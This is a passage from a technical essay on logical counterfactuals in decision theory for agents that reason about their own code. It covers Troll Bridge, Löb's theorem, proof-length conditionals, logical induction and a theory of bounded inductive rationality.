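 6.  □c                                from 5 and the agent's rule
 7.  □⊥                                from 4 and 6
 8.  b                                 from 2, 7 and the troll's rule
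 9.  □(c → b) → (c → b)                from 1 to 8
10.  c → b                             Löb's theorem, from 9
```

Line 4 holds because crossing cannot have two different payoffs, so two such proofs together would refute c. PA would then prove that crossing has payoff 10, since anything follows from a refuted sentence, and it would also prove that this proof exists. The agent crosses whenever there is such a proof, so PA would prove that the agent crosses. Since PA would also have refuted c, it would be inconsistent, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if PA proves that crossing ends badly, crossing ends badly, and by Löb's theorem PA proves outright that crossing ends badly. The agent compares −10 for crossing with 0 for staying, and stays.

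PA is consistent, so any program that crosses gets 10. Troll Bridge is also provably extensional, because the troll's rule does not mention what PA proves about the agent. Modal UDT crosses if it uses the stronger system PA+1, as the optimality theorem suggests. However, this agent does not cross if the troll checks whether PA+1 is consistent.

Demski objects to the agent's reason for refusing to cross, not to the refusal itself. An agent that acts on proofs in PA cannot prove that PA is consistent, so it cannot prove that the bridge is safe. One would expect such an agent to be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it has a proof that the bridge would blow up.

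A reader named Stuart noticed that the argument depends on details of the agent's code, and a table of heights confirms this. If the agent considers staying first, it stays at height 0. At height 1 it crosses because PA appears to rule out crossing, and it gets 10 because PA is consistent there. At every greater height it has a proof that crossing yields 10, so it crosses. Demski answers that it would be worrying if an agent's good sense depended on such a detail, and that one can adjust the troll to fit the agent. If the troll instead blows up the bridge when PA proves that the agent will not cross, the agent that considers staying first also refuses to cross. This version is Fallenstein's problem with the payoffs 10, 0 and −10.

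### Is the refusal a mistake?

One commenter on *Troll Bridge* retells the argument so that it sounds sane. Suppose I cross. Then I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which means I proved that I am consistent. Only an inconsistent reasoner can do that, so the bridge blows up, and I should not cross. Demski accepts the retelling but finds it neither obviously sane nor obviously insane.

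Demski's worry is easier to see in chess. A player sees that moving the queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves, but reasons that only poor players put their queen in danger and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate. The player wrongly concludes that the move is bad. The commenter replies that a player who is unsure of the checkmate may sensibly distrust such moves, and Demski concedes the point. It can be reasonable to expect more mistakes after a move that looks like a mistake. The reasoning is circular only if the expected mistakes are the only reason the move looks bad.

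By this standard, the case against the proof-based agent is not clear-cut. It never takes risks, so if it crossed without a sound proof of safety, something really would be wrong with it. Demski grants that its reasoning may be closer to the sane kind. The objection is stronger against an agent that weighs probabilities, because that agent could cross as a calculated risk.

Another defense is that the agent is right about itself. Anyone who knows its source code and sees it step onto the bridge should conclude that PA is inconsistent and expect an explosion. A different commenter accepts this for an onlooker but denies that the agent should use the same conditional when deciding. The onlooker takes the crossing as evidence, but the agent is choosing whether to cross, and its choice cannot make PA inconsistent. Demski agrees, and says the verdict on proof-based decision theory depends almost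 entirely on whether it is unreasonable for the agent to think it controls the consistency of PA. Some defenders of the theory hold that this belief is reasonable.

Demski compares Troll Bridge with Smoking Lesion, a standard objection to evidential decision theory. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* describes a world where smoking does not cause cancer, but some people are born with a brain lesion that causes both cancer and smoking. Evidential decision theory recommends not smoking, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. Most people find this absurd, since abstaining does not remove a lesion. In Troll Bridge, the inconsistency of PA takes the place of the lesion, because it would make the agent cross and the troll blow up the bridge. The proof-based agent adds "I cross" to what it knows, as it would an observation, and works out what follows.

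The agent cannot ignore everything that its action would reveal. In Newcomb's problem, it should infer from "I one-box" that the box is full. A commenter describes a bridge that is safe exactly if the agent would decide to cross it. There too, the agent should infer from crossing that the bridge is safe. Another commenter replies that "the bridge is safe if and only if I cross" is also true of an unsafe bridge that the agent is not going to cross, in which case it is right not to cross. The material equivalence can hold because safety depends on the decision or because both sides happen to be false. Provability doesn't distinguish these cases either. PA proves both "if I one-box, the box is full" and "if I cross, PA is inconsistent", although only the contents of the box depend on what the agent's program returns.

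This is why it is hard to stop the agent from reasoning "I cross, so I am mad." The agent needs the chicken rule, or something like it, to avoid spurious proofs, but the rule also makes it cross in the models where PA is inconsistent. Demski considers two responses: giving up the rule, which would let the far more common spurious proofs back in, or accepting that Troll Bridge may be too hard for any agent. A third possibility is to develop a full account of what would follow from each action, which would make the rule unnecessary.

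### Vacuists and impossible worlds

Philosophers have their own dispute about suppositions that cannot be true. David Lewis's semantics makes every counterpossible (a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent) true. He suggested reacting to an impossible supposition with a shrug: "If that were so, anything you like would be true!" (quoted in Kocurek).

Timothy Williamson, another vacuist, explains why some counterpossibles still sound false. If two conclusions exclude each other, we treat "if A were so, B would be so" and "if A were so, C would be so" as excluding each other too. This rule of thumb is reliable when A is possible but misleads us when A is impossible, because both conditionals are then true. Benson-Tilsen's agents follow a similar rule by recording a single payoff for each action, and it can mislead them in the same way once PA refutes an action.

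In *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, Berto and colleagues defend the opposing view that some counterpossibles are false. One of their objections is that "if it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" and "if it were raining and not raining, it would not be raining" do not sound incompatible, although Williamson's rule of thumb predicts that they should. Williamson allows that we sometimes override the rule. Kocurek says this makes it hard to say what would count as evidence against Williamson's explanation.

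Nonvacuists such as Daniel Nolan usually keep Lewis's semantics and add impossible worlds. A counterfactual is then true if its conclusion holds in all the closest worlds, possible or not, in which its "if" part holds. Few metaphysicians now find impossible worlds mysterious as objects, because one can take them to be sets of sentences. The difficulty is saying which of them are close to the actual world. Nolan discusses the Strangeness of Impossibility, the principle that every possible world is closer to the actual world than any impossible one. Nonvacuists disagree about this principle, and Nolan rejects it.

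One of David Vander Laan's examples against the principle closely resembles Troll Bridge. A graduate student writes a program that searches for a contradiction in PA and prints "Contradiction!" if it finds one. The claim that PA would be consistent if the program were to print "Contradiction!" seems false. Yet a hardware fault could make the program print the word in a possible world, and PA is consistent in every possible world. To judge the claim false, we have to hold fixed that the computer works properly, and so consider an impossible world in which PA is inconsistent.

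Defenders of the refusal can use this example. The agent in Troll Bridge crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent, and PA proves this, so crossing indicates a contradiction just as printing the word does. But the student designed the program to detect contradictions, and it would do so whatever anyone believed about it. The agent crosses only if PA is inconsistent because it accepts the argument against crossing. Vander Laan's example therefore supports the onlooker's conditional better than it supports using that conditional to decide.

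### What a theory of choice has to settle

A theory of choice can leave open whether vacuism is true of English. If it is, an agent has to compare its actions using a relation that "if … would" does not express. *Cheating Death in Damascus* similarly states that a full specification of functional decision theory requires a "non-trivial theory of logical counterfactuals". Functional decision theory is a relative of UDT that evaluates each action by what would happen if the agent's decision algorithm returned it. Declaring all counterpossibles false would not help, because the agent would again have no way to rank its actions.

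Kocurek argues that most people can avoid impossible suppositions. Someone who does not know which algorithm describes their decisions can suppose that it recommends one-boxing, whichever algorithm it is. This supposition is possible because they might have had a different algorithm. It becomes impossible only if they are certain which function they compute and would remain certain while supposing that it returns something else. A program that reads its own source code may be in that position.

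Such a program could still suppose that a different program stood in its place. This works if all programs that take the same action get the same payoff. It fails with the Newcomb predictor that fills the second box only if PA proves that the agent one-boxes. A program that always one-boxes gets $1,000,000. A program that one-boxes exactly if PA is consistent also one-boxes, but it gets nothing because PA cannot prove its own consistency. Supposing that "a one-boxing program stood here" therefore does not determine a single payoff.

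As Kocurek notes, an agent that is certain of its own code has to reject the Strangeness of Impossibility, the principle that any possible world is closer than any impossible one. When the agent supposes that it returns another action, it considers an impossible world in which the same function has a different value. That world has to count as closer than a possible world in which a cosmic ray changes the output or the agent runs other code. The theory therefore has to take a side in the philosophers' dispute over this principle.

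It must also decide which reading of a conditional matters. Kocurek describes a detective who has narrowed the suspects to Jones and Smith and then learns that Smith was abroad. "If it hadn't been Jones, it would have been Smith" is true as a claim about the detective's earlier evidence but false as a claim about what could have happened. Barbara Vetter holds that counterpossibles are informative only when we read them as claims about evidence, which is how an onlooker reads "if the agent crosses, PA is inconsistent". Those who object to the agent's refusal to cross want an informative conditional about what could have happened. If Vetter is right, ordinary language does not supply one.

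Agents that reason with probabilities face a further difficulty. Wolfgang Schwarz worries that supposing a contradiction could make both A and not-A certain, although their probabilities must add up to 1. Kocurek answers that "not" has two uses, one in the agent's reasoning and one in the theorist's description of it, and that the laws of probability have to hold only for the second. This shows that the calculation can be coherent, but not which probabilities the agent should assign. There are methods for discovering causes from data, but no established method for discovering what depends on a program's output.

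### Conditions for an adequate conditional

The failures above suggest what a conditional would have to do if an agent is to rely on it:

- *It should not become trivial when its "if" part is refuted.* Otherwise the program that always returns Low appears to earn the highest payoff by returning Med.
- *It should not be true merely because the agent would act on it.* Löb's theorem produces such conditionals in both the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge.
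- *Supposing an unusual action should not mean supposing a breakdown of logic.* In Fallenstein's problem, action 1 should lead to the best outcome, although modal UDT takes it only where PA is inconsistent.
- *It should change what depends on the agent's program and leave everything else alone.* The prediction in Newcomb's problem should vary with the action, and the consistency of PA should not.
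- *It should leave a payoff open if the agent cannot settle the facts behind it.* An agent that cannot prove PA consistent may be unable to prove that the bridge is safe, but it should not be able to prove that the bridge would blow up.
- *It should not depend on the order in which the agent considers its actions.* With the same troll, an agent that considers crossing first proves that crossing pays −10, and one that considers staying first proves that it pays 10.

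## Proposed accounts of counterlogical conditionals

No known account of "if this program returned action a" clearly meets all of these conditions. The main proposals replace the provable conditional with a dependency graph, a comparison of proof lengths, proofs in a system too weak to predict the agent, or probabilities. Another approach drops such conditionals and has the agent learn from the payoffs it receives.

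### Intervening on a logical graph

Causal decision theory sets the agent's action directly and keeps fixed whatever the action does not cause. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, instead set the output of the function that chooses the action. Kocurek writes the expected payoff of an action a under functional decision theory (FDT) as

Σₛ P(s ‖ δ returns a) · V(a, s),

where δ is the agent's function, V(a, s) is the payoff of a in state s, and P(s ‖ X) is the probability that s would hold if X were true. Replacing "δ returns a" with "the agent does a" gives causal decision theory.

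Soares and Fallenstein consider calculating these probabilities from a graph with nodes for both programs and physical events. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of A(), arrows run from the node for A() to both players' moves. To evaluate an action, the agent sets that node to the action, works out what changes downstream, and records the expected payoff.

In the graph for the five-and-ten problem, an arrow runs from A() to U(). Setting A() to 10 makes U() return 10, and setting it to 5 makes U() return 5, so the agent takes the $10. A proof that the agent takes the $5 would make no difference, because setting a node overrides whatever previously determined its value. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction changes along with the choice. In Troll Bridge, no arrow runs from the agent's program to the consistency of PA, so an agent that is confident that PA is consistent crosses the bridge.

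The graph also gives the usual verdict in Smoking Lesion, which is to smoke, since the lesion does not depend on the agent's program. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) considers a lesion that affects the decision rule. FDT still seems to recommend smoking there, because what other people with the same rule decide is irrelevant to you. More controversially, in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, FDT recommends leaving the $1,000 even if you can see the million, because the predictor would probably have left the second box empty for a program that takes both. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this result, while some critics count it against the theory.

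In each of these cases, the person who drew the graph already knew what depends on what. Soares and Fallenstein see two obstacles to constructing it from a description of the world. The first is recognizing the agent's algorithm in other physical systems, even if the opponent's program uses another language or is deliberately obscure. This includes recognizing inexact copies. An opponent might copy the agent's move 80% of the time and do the opposite otherwise, so its move should depend on both A() and a source of randomness. The second is specifying how a change in one program's output affects programs that do not refer to it but are correlated with it, such as a program that relies on a rough model of the agent.

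A rule that links two programs whenever PA proves that their outputs are equal would link far too many programs. If A() is an ordinary program that returns 5, PA proves that its output equals that of any subroutine that returns 5. Setting A()'s output to 10 would then also change the output of the subroutine that gives the value of the $5 bill.

Soares and Fallenstein point out that a good theory of how such changes spread would make the graph unnecessary. The world is a program that contains the agent, so one could use the theory to work out directly what A() = a implies for the world. This led them to proof-based UDT, which uses provable implication in place of the missing theory.

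Kocurek suggests that when we suppose a function has a different value, we treat the words or symbols as having a different meaning. To assess a counterpossible, one looks for interpretations that make its "if" part true and checks whether its conclusion is true under them. Kocurek concedes that this is not a complete theory, because there are so many possible interpretations. He also suggests that artificial agents could learn which graphs work best from the payoffs they bring.

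*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) also starts from a model, using structural equations to specify how each variable in a decision problem depends on others. Under its "personal decision theory", agents maximize their own counterfactual payoff according to a subjective model. This theory is optimal, under certain assumptions, when theories are judged by what would happen if a whole population had to follow them. It covers how an agent should use such a model, but a program that knows its own code still needs a way to build one.

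The graph approach doesn't use the provability operator, so Löb's theorem cannot produce misleading conditionals as long as the graph's arrows do not come from proofs about the agent. But the approach requires already knowing what depends on what, which the provable conditional was meant to establish.

### Comparing proof lengths

Scott Garrabrant proposed keeping provable conditionals but taking the length of their proofs into account. He conjectured informally that ψ is a genuine counterfactual consequence of φ if the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → ¬ψ. He left "much shorter" and "genuine" undefined. The conjecture gives only a sufficient condition, so it may not settle whether a given conditional is genuine.

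The conjecture gives the right payoff in the five-and-ten problem. A proof that taking the $10 bill pays 10 takes a few lines from the code of U(). A proof that it does not pay 10 has to refute A() = 10, which usually requires going through the agent's code. If the agent simply returns 5, that refutation is short too, so both conditionals have short proofs and the conjecture gives no answer. Refuting the "if" part therefore does not by itself lead to a wrong answer, because it makes opposite conclusions about equally easy to prove.

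The conjecture fails in Fallenstein's problem, which penalizes an action if the agent provably does not take it. PA proves that action 1 leads to the worst outcome and does not prove that the agent won't take action 1, so it cannot prove that action 1 does not lead to the worst outcome. If we count a missing proof as infinitely long, the conjecture selects the conditional that PA proves, which seems to be the wrong one.

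Sam Eisenstat found a similar case, which *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents with this code:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 10 if PA is consistent else 0
    return 5

def A():
    if PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10": return 1
    return 2
```

PA proves that action 1 pays 0. To see why, add the assumption "A() = 1 and U() ≠ 0" to PA and reason as follows:

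1. PA is consistent, because otherwise action 1 would pay 0.
2. The agent took action 1, so its search succeeded, and PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10".
3. PA can verify that the search succeeds, so PA also proves "A() = 1", and therefore "U() = 10".
4. Since PA is consistent, it does not refute "A() = 1 and U() ≠ 0".

The last line means that PA together with the assumption is consistent. The extended system therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. So PA refutes the assumption and proves "A() = 1 → U() = 0". PA does not prove "A() = 1 → U() ≠ 0", because at height 0 the agent takes action 1 and gets 0.

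Limiting the agent's search to proofs of at most n symbols makes no difference. PA can then prove both that action 1 yields 0 if taken and that it yields 10 if taken, since running the agent shows that it does not take action 1. But the proof for 0 needs only about log n symbols, while any proof for 10 must exceed the limit, because otherwise the agent would find it and take action 1.

The essay traces the problem to step 2, which it calls "causally backwards". The agent's action results from its search, but the argument infers the success of the search from the action. An intervention on a causal graph would block this inference by cutting the arrow from the search to the action. The essay concludes that logic does not yet have a good counterpart to that operation.

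Patrick LaVictoire revived the conjecture with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell. In *Proof length and logical counterfactuals revisited*, conclusions receive degrees of support. Let d(φ) be the length of the shortest proof of φ from a given set of axioms. The value of φ is then

ν(φ) = d(¬φ) / (d(φ) + d(¬φ)).

If the shortest proof of φ has 100 symbols and the shortest proof of ¬φ has 900, the value of φ is 0.9. The axioms are those of PA+n, for some large n, together with A() = a. These axioms may be inconsistent, but the values remain informative if the shortest proof of a contradiction is long. This fits the intuition that we can say quite a lot about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, but hardly anything about what would follow if 1 + 1 were 3.

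In the five-and-ten problem, adding A() = 10 gives a short proof that the payoff is 10. Proving any other payoff requires finding a contradiction. In Eisenstat's example, adding the axioms "PA is consistent" and "A() = 1" gives a proof in a few lines that the payoff is 10. A proof that the payoff is 0 apparently has to go through Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so LaVictoire expected 10 to have a value near 1. A commenter objected that mathematicians add useful theorems to the statements they start from. Adding Gödel's theorem would not change what is provable, but it would make the contradiction much easier to reach. The values therefore depend on how one happens to write the axioms.

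Eisenstat then found a counterexample to a stronger version that assumes PA is sound, not merely consistent. Let X be a sentence unrelated to the decision, with no short proof or refutation. Action a yields 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false, while action b always yields 5. The agent takes a if it finds a short proof in PA that a yields 10, and otherwise takes b. There is no such proof, so it takes b. Now suppose it takes a. Its search must have succeeded, so PA proves that a yields 10, and since PA is sound, a yields 10. This argument is short even if X is false, in which case a would seem to yield 0.

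This is backward reasoning again, but ruling it out entirely may be too strict. A commenter argued that an agent seems to need some inference from an action to the mathematics behind it to recognize that a related program would act similarly. In the discussion of *A new proposal for logical counterfactuals*, Eisenstat said the counterexample is not deep, because statements that are hard to evaluate are easy to construct. This makes the counterexample more worrying for this approach.

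*Counterfactual Induction* builds proof-length conditionals into a system of prices for sentences, using a generalized form of probability. But changing how an agent uses proof lengths does not remove the problem posed by Löb's theorem. According to *Troll Bridge*, proof-length conditionals essentially generalize the chicken rule, and Eisenstat's argument about the bridge was originally a counterexample to them. These conditionals still use a provability operator, but with a proof length attached, so GL no longer describes them, though the bounded Löb theorem still applies.

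### Using a system too weak to predict the agent

Fallenstein's test for third-person counterfactuals accepts a provable conditional only if PA does not refute its "if" part. The test keeps all of GL and works best when PA cannot prove which action the agent will take. In the five-and-ten problem, if modal UDT considers the $5 bill first, PA refutes neither action, so the test gives a payoff of 5 for taking the $5 bill and 10 for taking the $10 bill. If the agent considers the $10 bill first, PA refutes taking the $5 bill, so the test gives no payoff for it, although the bill is still worth $5.

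Judging the agent from a stronger system can also help. A reader of *Third-person counterfactuals* suggested accepting an answer from any extension of PA by a true axiom, as long as the extended system does not refute the action. Fallenstein's reply adds that consistency axioms should be enough. Take the world that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if it is not, where the original test gives no answer about action 1:

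| | Height 0 | Height 1 | Height 2 | Height 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modal UDT takes | action 1 | action 2 | action 1 | action 2 |
| Outcome | second best | second best | best | second best |

PA+1 excludes height 0. Among the remaining heights, the agent takes action 1 only at height 2, where it gets the best outcome. The revised test therefore correctly finds that action 1 leads to the best outcome and action 2 to the second best. It also shows that the agent chose badly. PA+3 proves that the agent does not take action 1, so it gives no answer about that action.

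With consistency axioms, the revised test can never give conflicting answers. Raising n removes heights from the bottom of the chain. Once an action has the same outcome at every remaining height where the agent takes it, removing more of those heights cannot change the answer. If the agent does not actually take the action, the answer is the outcome at the greatest height where it does.

This also explains why stronger axioms do not correct the answer in Fallenstein's problem, where the agent takes action 1 only at height 0. Löb's theorem still determines what can be proved about the agent, and therefore which strange models the test must use.

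Making the answer depend on the judge's knowledge creates another difficulty. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* points out that a choice can be undetermined for an agent but already determined for an observer with more computing power. The two then disagree about material conditionals, so one cannot easily judge whether the other chose well. Using a weak system makes the observer uncertain again, but this may not be the same uncertainty the agent had when it chose.

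### Putting prices on sentences

An agent facing an unfamiliar program may have to act before it finds a proof of what the program will do. For such cases, Levine recommends logical induction, a method of assigning graded confidence to mathematical sentences. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats each sentence as a stock worth $1 if the sentence is true. Each day, the inductor sets prices between 0 and 1, which serve as probabilities, while a separate process slowly reveals more theorems. The main requirement is that no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The prices can therefore reflect patterns before there is a proof, including patterns in the results of long calculations and in the inductor's own probabilities.

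An agent can use these prices to estimate its payoff conditional on each action. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) tests this on a series of five-and-ten problems. The agent takes the $5 if its expected payoff is higher conditional on taking the $5 than on taking the $10. Otherwise it takes the $10.

The agent can go on taking the $5 forever. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and makes conditional bets, which are called off if the condition is false. The trader bets that the agent gets 5 if it takes the $5 and almost nothing if it takes the $10. The agent takes the $5, so the first bet is accurate and the second is called off. The trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round. The false expectation about the $10 survives because the agent never takes the $10 and so never tests it. This resembles a spurious proof but does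 not require Löb's theorem.

In the discussion of Garrabrant's essay, Slepnev noted that agents with a halting oracle solve this problem without a chicken rule, so the difficulty might lie only in the approximation. Eisenstat agreed that this example can be avoided, for example by giving probability 1 to everything already proved and making the prices respect propositional logic. But the method is meant for problems where the agent cannot prove the payoffs in time and has to learn from experience.

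### Forced exploration and two obstacles

One remedy, a probabilistic version of the chicken rule, is to take any action whose probability falls below some small number ε. The agent then takes the $10 often enough to learn its value, and ends up taking it in all but a fraction ε of rounds. However, an agent that tries everything will eventually try something disastrous.

Garrabrant's first obstacle is that exploring an action may not show what would happen if the agent chose it deliberately. Let the payoff be

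A + 100 · P(A = 5),

where A is 5 or 10 and P is the probability that the agent's own inductor gives to its taking 5. (Garrabrant scales the payoffs down, which does not affect the choice.) An agent that reliably takes 5 gets about 105, and one that reliably takes 10 gets about 10. But the inductor cannot tell in advance when the agent will explore. In any round, the prediction is the same whether the agent explores or not, so taking 10 seems to bring 5 more than taking 5. The agent learns to take 10 and loses nearly all of the reward for being predictable. Exploration has cut the link between prediction and action, the same trouble that Slepnev saw with random actions in Newcomb's problem. For the same reason, such an agent defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a similarly powerful opponent that tries to imitate it.

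The second obstacle remains even if the predictor is powerful enough to foresee exploration. Suppose the agent knows a bit b, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the predictor does not. The payoff is A, plus 100 if b = 1 and the predictor expects that the agent would take 5 if b were 0. The best policy is to take 5 when b = 0 and 10 when b = 1, for payoffs of 5 and 110, or 57.5 on average. But when b = 0 the agent gains nothing by taking 5, and when b = 1 it can no longer affect what it would do if b were 0. It therefore takes 10 in both cases and gets about 10.

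With ordinary uncertainty, UDT solves this by choosing a policy before taking the bit into account. An agent that uses a logical inductor has no suitable earlier state to return to, because the inductor's probabilities change as it calculates and do not come from updating a fixed starting distribution. Garrabrant notes that the agent would want to commit in advance to taking 5 when b = 0, so it would prefer a different decision theory.

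*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) addresses a related problem, how to predict a world that contains agents using the same predictor. It gives Bayesian agents an oracle whose answers must be correct about universes that consult that same oracle. A consistent set of predictions replaces the self-referential sentences of provability logic. Whether an agent should choose an action based on what it predicts given each one is a further question, which Troll Bridge tests.

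### Troll Bridge with probabilities

Demski extends *Troll Bridge* to an agent that gives probability 1 to whatever it can prove. The agent crosses if its probability of crossing is 0 and stays if its probability of staying is 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, or stays if the two are tied. If the agent crosses because its probability of crossing was 0, the troll blows up the bridge.

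The agent can reason as follows. Suppose there is a proof that crossing yields −10, and suppose I cross. Given the proof, the expected payoff of crossing is −10, while staying yields 0, so I would not have crossed for the payoff. My probability of crossing must have been 0, so the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing yields −10. Therefore, if it is provable that crossing yields −10, then crossing yields −10. By Löb's theorem, it is provable, so the agent stays.

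This agent is supposed to weigh risks, so its refusal to cross can't be defended on the grounds that a proof-based agent never takes them. It would refuse even if an explosion had a utility of -0.000001 and a safe crossing had a utility of 10, because it is certain that crossing would cause an explosion.

Exploration does not help if the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses in order to explore. According to Demski, an agent that uses logical induction with exploration might cross safely for a long time and collect 10 each time. Eventually it notices the Löbian argument and stops. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards without logical reasoning, may also fail to cross if the troll punishes exploration. But it can cross if it starts optimistic enough, whereas the Löbian argument applies regardless of the agent's initial probabilities.

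In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski concludes that an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional ones. Letting them differ freely would block the argument against crossing, because the agent could expect crossing to yield 10 even after proving that it yields −10. But Demski argues that someone could exploit such an agent with a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that it accepts one by one and that together guarantee it a loss.

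He proposes that counterfactual and conditional expectations should agree in reality without being the same thing. Suppose both are 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. Then no Dutch book is available against the agent. The Löbian argument depends on what the agent would do if there were a proof that crossing yields −10. In that case the conditional expectation for crossing would fall, but the counterfactual one need not, so the agent might still cross. The argument therefore fails, there is no such proof, and the two expectations continue to agree.

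Demski requires only that the agent's counterfactuals be correct about actions it really takes and approach its conditional expectations as it learns. Nobody has built such an agent, and Demski has not found a precise set of rules that ensures these properties. Rules that are too loose leave the agent open to Dutch books, and rules that force counterfactuals to follow every proof allow the Löbian argument again. If the agent were built, Löb's theorem would still hold for what it can prove, but its choice would no longer have to follow from the theorem.

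### Testing promises instead

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, do without counterlogical conditionals. Their agent faces a series of decision problems, chooses an option in each, and receives a payoff between 0 and 1. The theory does not define what the other options would have paid. Instead, there is a list of *hypotheses*, procedures that recommend an option and promise a payoff in each round. The agent also announces an estimate of its own payoff. A boundedly rational inductive agent has to meet two requirements:

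- *No overestimation*: in the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its payoffs.
- *Coverage*: if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent tests it by following its recommendations. The hypothesis's record, the sum of the payoffs in these tests minus the sum of its promises, has to fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

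One can build such an agent by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the payoff it promises, up to the money it has. The winner chooses the agent's action, pays its bid, and receives the actual payoff. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, which adds up to an unlimited amount over time, so early losses never permanently exclude it. The combined allowance of all hypotheses per round shrinks toward zero.

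In the five-and-ten problem, suppose taking the $5 bill gives a reward of 0.5 and taking the $10 bill gives a reward of 1. One hypothesis always recommends the $10 bill and predicts a reward of 1. It is correct in every test, so its record never falls below zero, and the agent can therefore estimate less than 1 only finitely often. Since the agent must not overestimate, its average reward approaches 1, which means it takes the $10 bill in almost all rounds. The wealthy trader in Garrabrant's example could avoid having its claim about the $10 tested, but this agent has to test any hypothesis that keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent expects.

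The same reasoning applies to a choice between two options, where the first pays 1/2 and the second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first, and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent, which knows all mathematical truths, has no consistent choice here, because knowing that it would choose either option would make it prefer the other. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns that choosing the second option pays 0, so it settles on the first. It also learns to one-box in Newcomb's problem.

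The choice not to define payoffs for untaken options matters because much of the literature on learning asks agents to minimize *regret*, which depends on those payoffs. Regret is the difference between the best option's payoff and the agent's own. Oesterheld and colleagues give a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent takes option 1 with probability p. Option 1's payoff is 1/4 + p/2, and option 2's is p/4 higher. The agent's expected payoff is highest at p = 1, where it is 3/4. Its expected regret is p²/4, which is lowest at p = 0, where its payoff is only 1/4. An agent that minimizes regret therefore gets a third of the payoff it could have had.

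In Troll Bridge, the agent learns to cross if the troll blows up the bridge only when PA is inconsistent. Because PA is consistent, a hypothesis that recommends crossing and promises the payoff for a safe crossing is always right about the payoff. The agent does not need to prove that the bridge is safe. It also learns to take action 1 in Fallenstein's problem, since PA never proves that the agent avoids an action that it takes. A hypothesis may use proofs to set its promises, but a Löbian proof that an option is bad cannot keep the agent from testing a hypothesis that promises more. A troll that punishes tests could still teach the agent to stay off the bridge, though through bad experience rather than a misleading proof.

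These guarantees hold only in the limit, so the theory cannot be used to judge a single decision. The agent may choose badly for a long time before it learns, and it aims only at the current round's payoff. Testing hypotheses is dangerous if one mistake would be irreversible, which is also Demski's objection to forced exploration. The agent needs somewhat more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Otherwise, a hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice, recommend something else, and promise a payoff of 1. The agent would never test this hypothesis, even though it promised more than the agent's estimate whenever that estimate was below 1.

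The theory also does not determine what happens when two such agents meet. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they can learn to cooperate and get 2 each. They can also settle near a pattern in which both cooperate in three rounds out of five and the same player exploits the other in the remaining two, for averages of 2.4 and 1.2. Any such pattern is possible if both players average more than the 1 they could guarantee by defecting.

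The general theorem behind the five-and-ten result contains a material conditional. If a simple procedure identifies an option and a payoff L such that "if the agent takes this option, it gets at least L" is true in every round, then the agent's average payoff is at least L in the long run. If the agent never takes the option, this condition is true even with L = 1, the highest possible payoff. The theorem then implies that the agent averages 1 from its other options, so the vacuous conditional does no harm. A search that starts from the highest payoff protects a proof-based agent in the same way.
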